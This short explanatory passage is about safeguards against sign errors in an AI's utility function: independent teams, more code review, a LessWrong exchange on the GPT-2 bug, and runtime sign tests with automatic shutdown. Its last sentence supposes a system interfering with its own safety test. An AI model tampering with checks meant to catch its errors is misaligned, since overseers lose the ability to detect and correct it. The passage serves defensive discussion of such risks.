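The easiest safeguard is ordinary testing. Reducing Suffering suggests having independent teams specify the utility function, so that one team's sign error would show up as a disagreement. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that an extra hour or so of reading the code could have prevented the GPT-2 bug. Another replied that urging other developers to worry about such bugs would mainly make machine-learning researchers more likely to dismiss concerns about AI risk. The first participant conceded that raising the issue would take more subtlety, but still considered it a vastly easier problem than AI alignment in general.

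Checks before deployment cannot catch a setting that someone changes afterwards. The same sign test would have to run on the live system after every update, and the system would have to stop automatically if the test failed. This would protect only against errors that appear before the system can interfere with the test.
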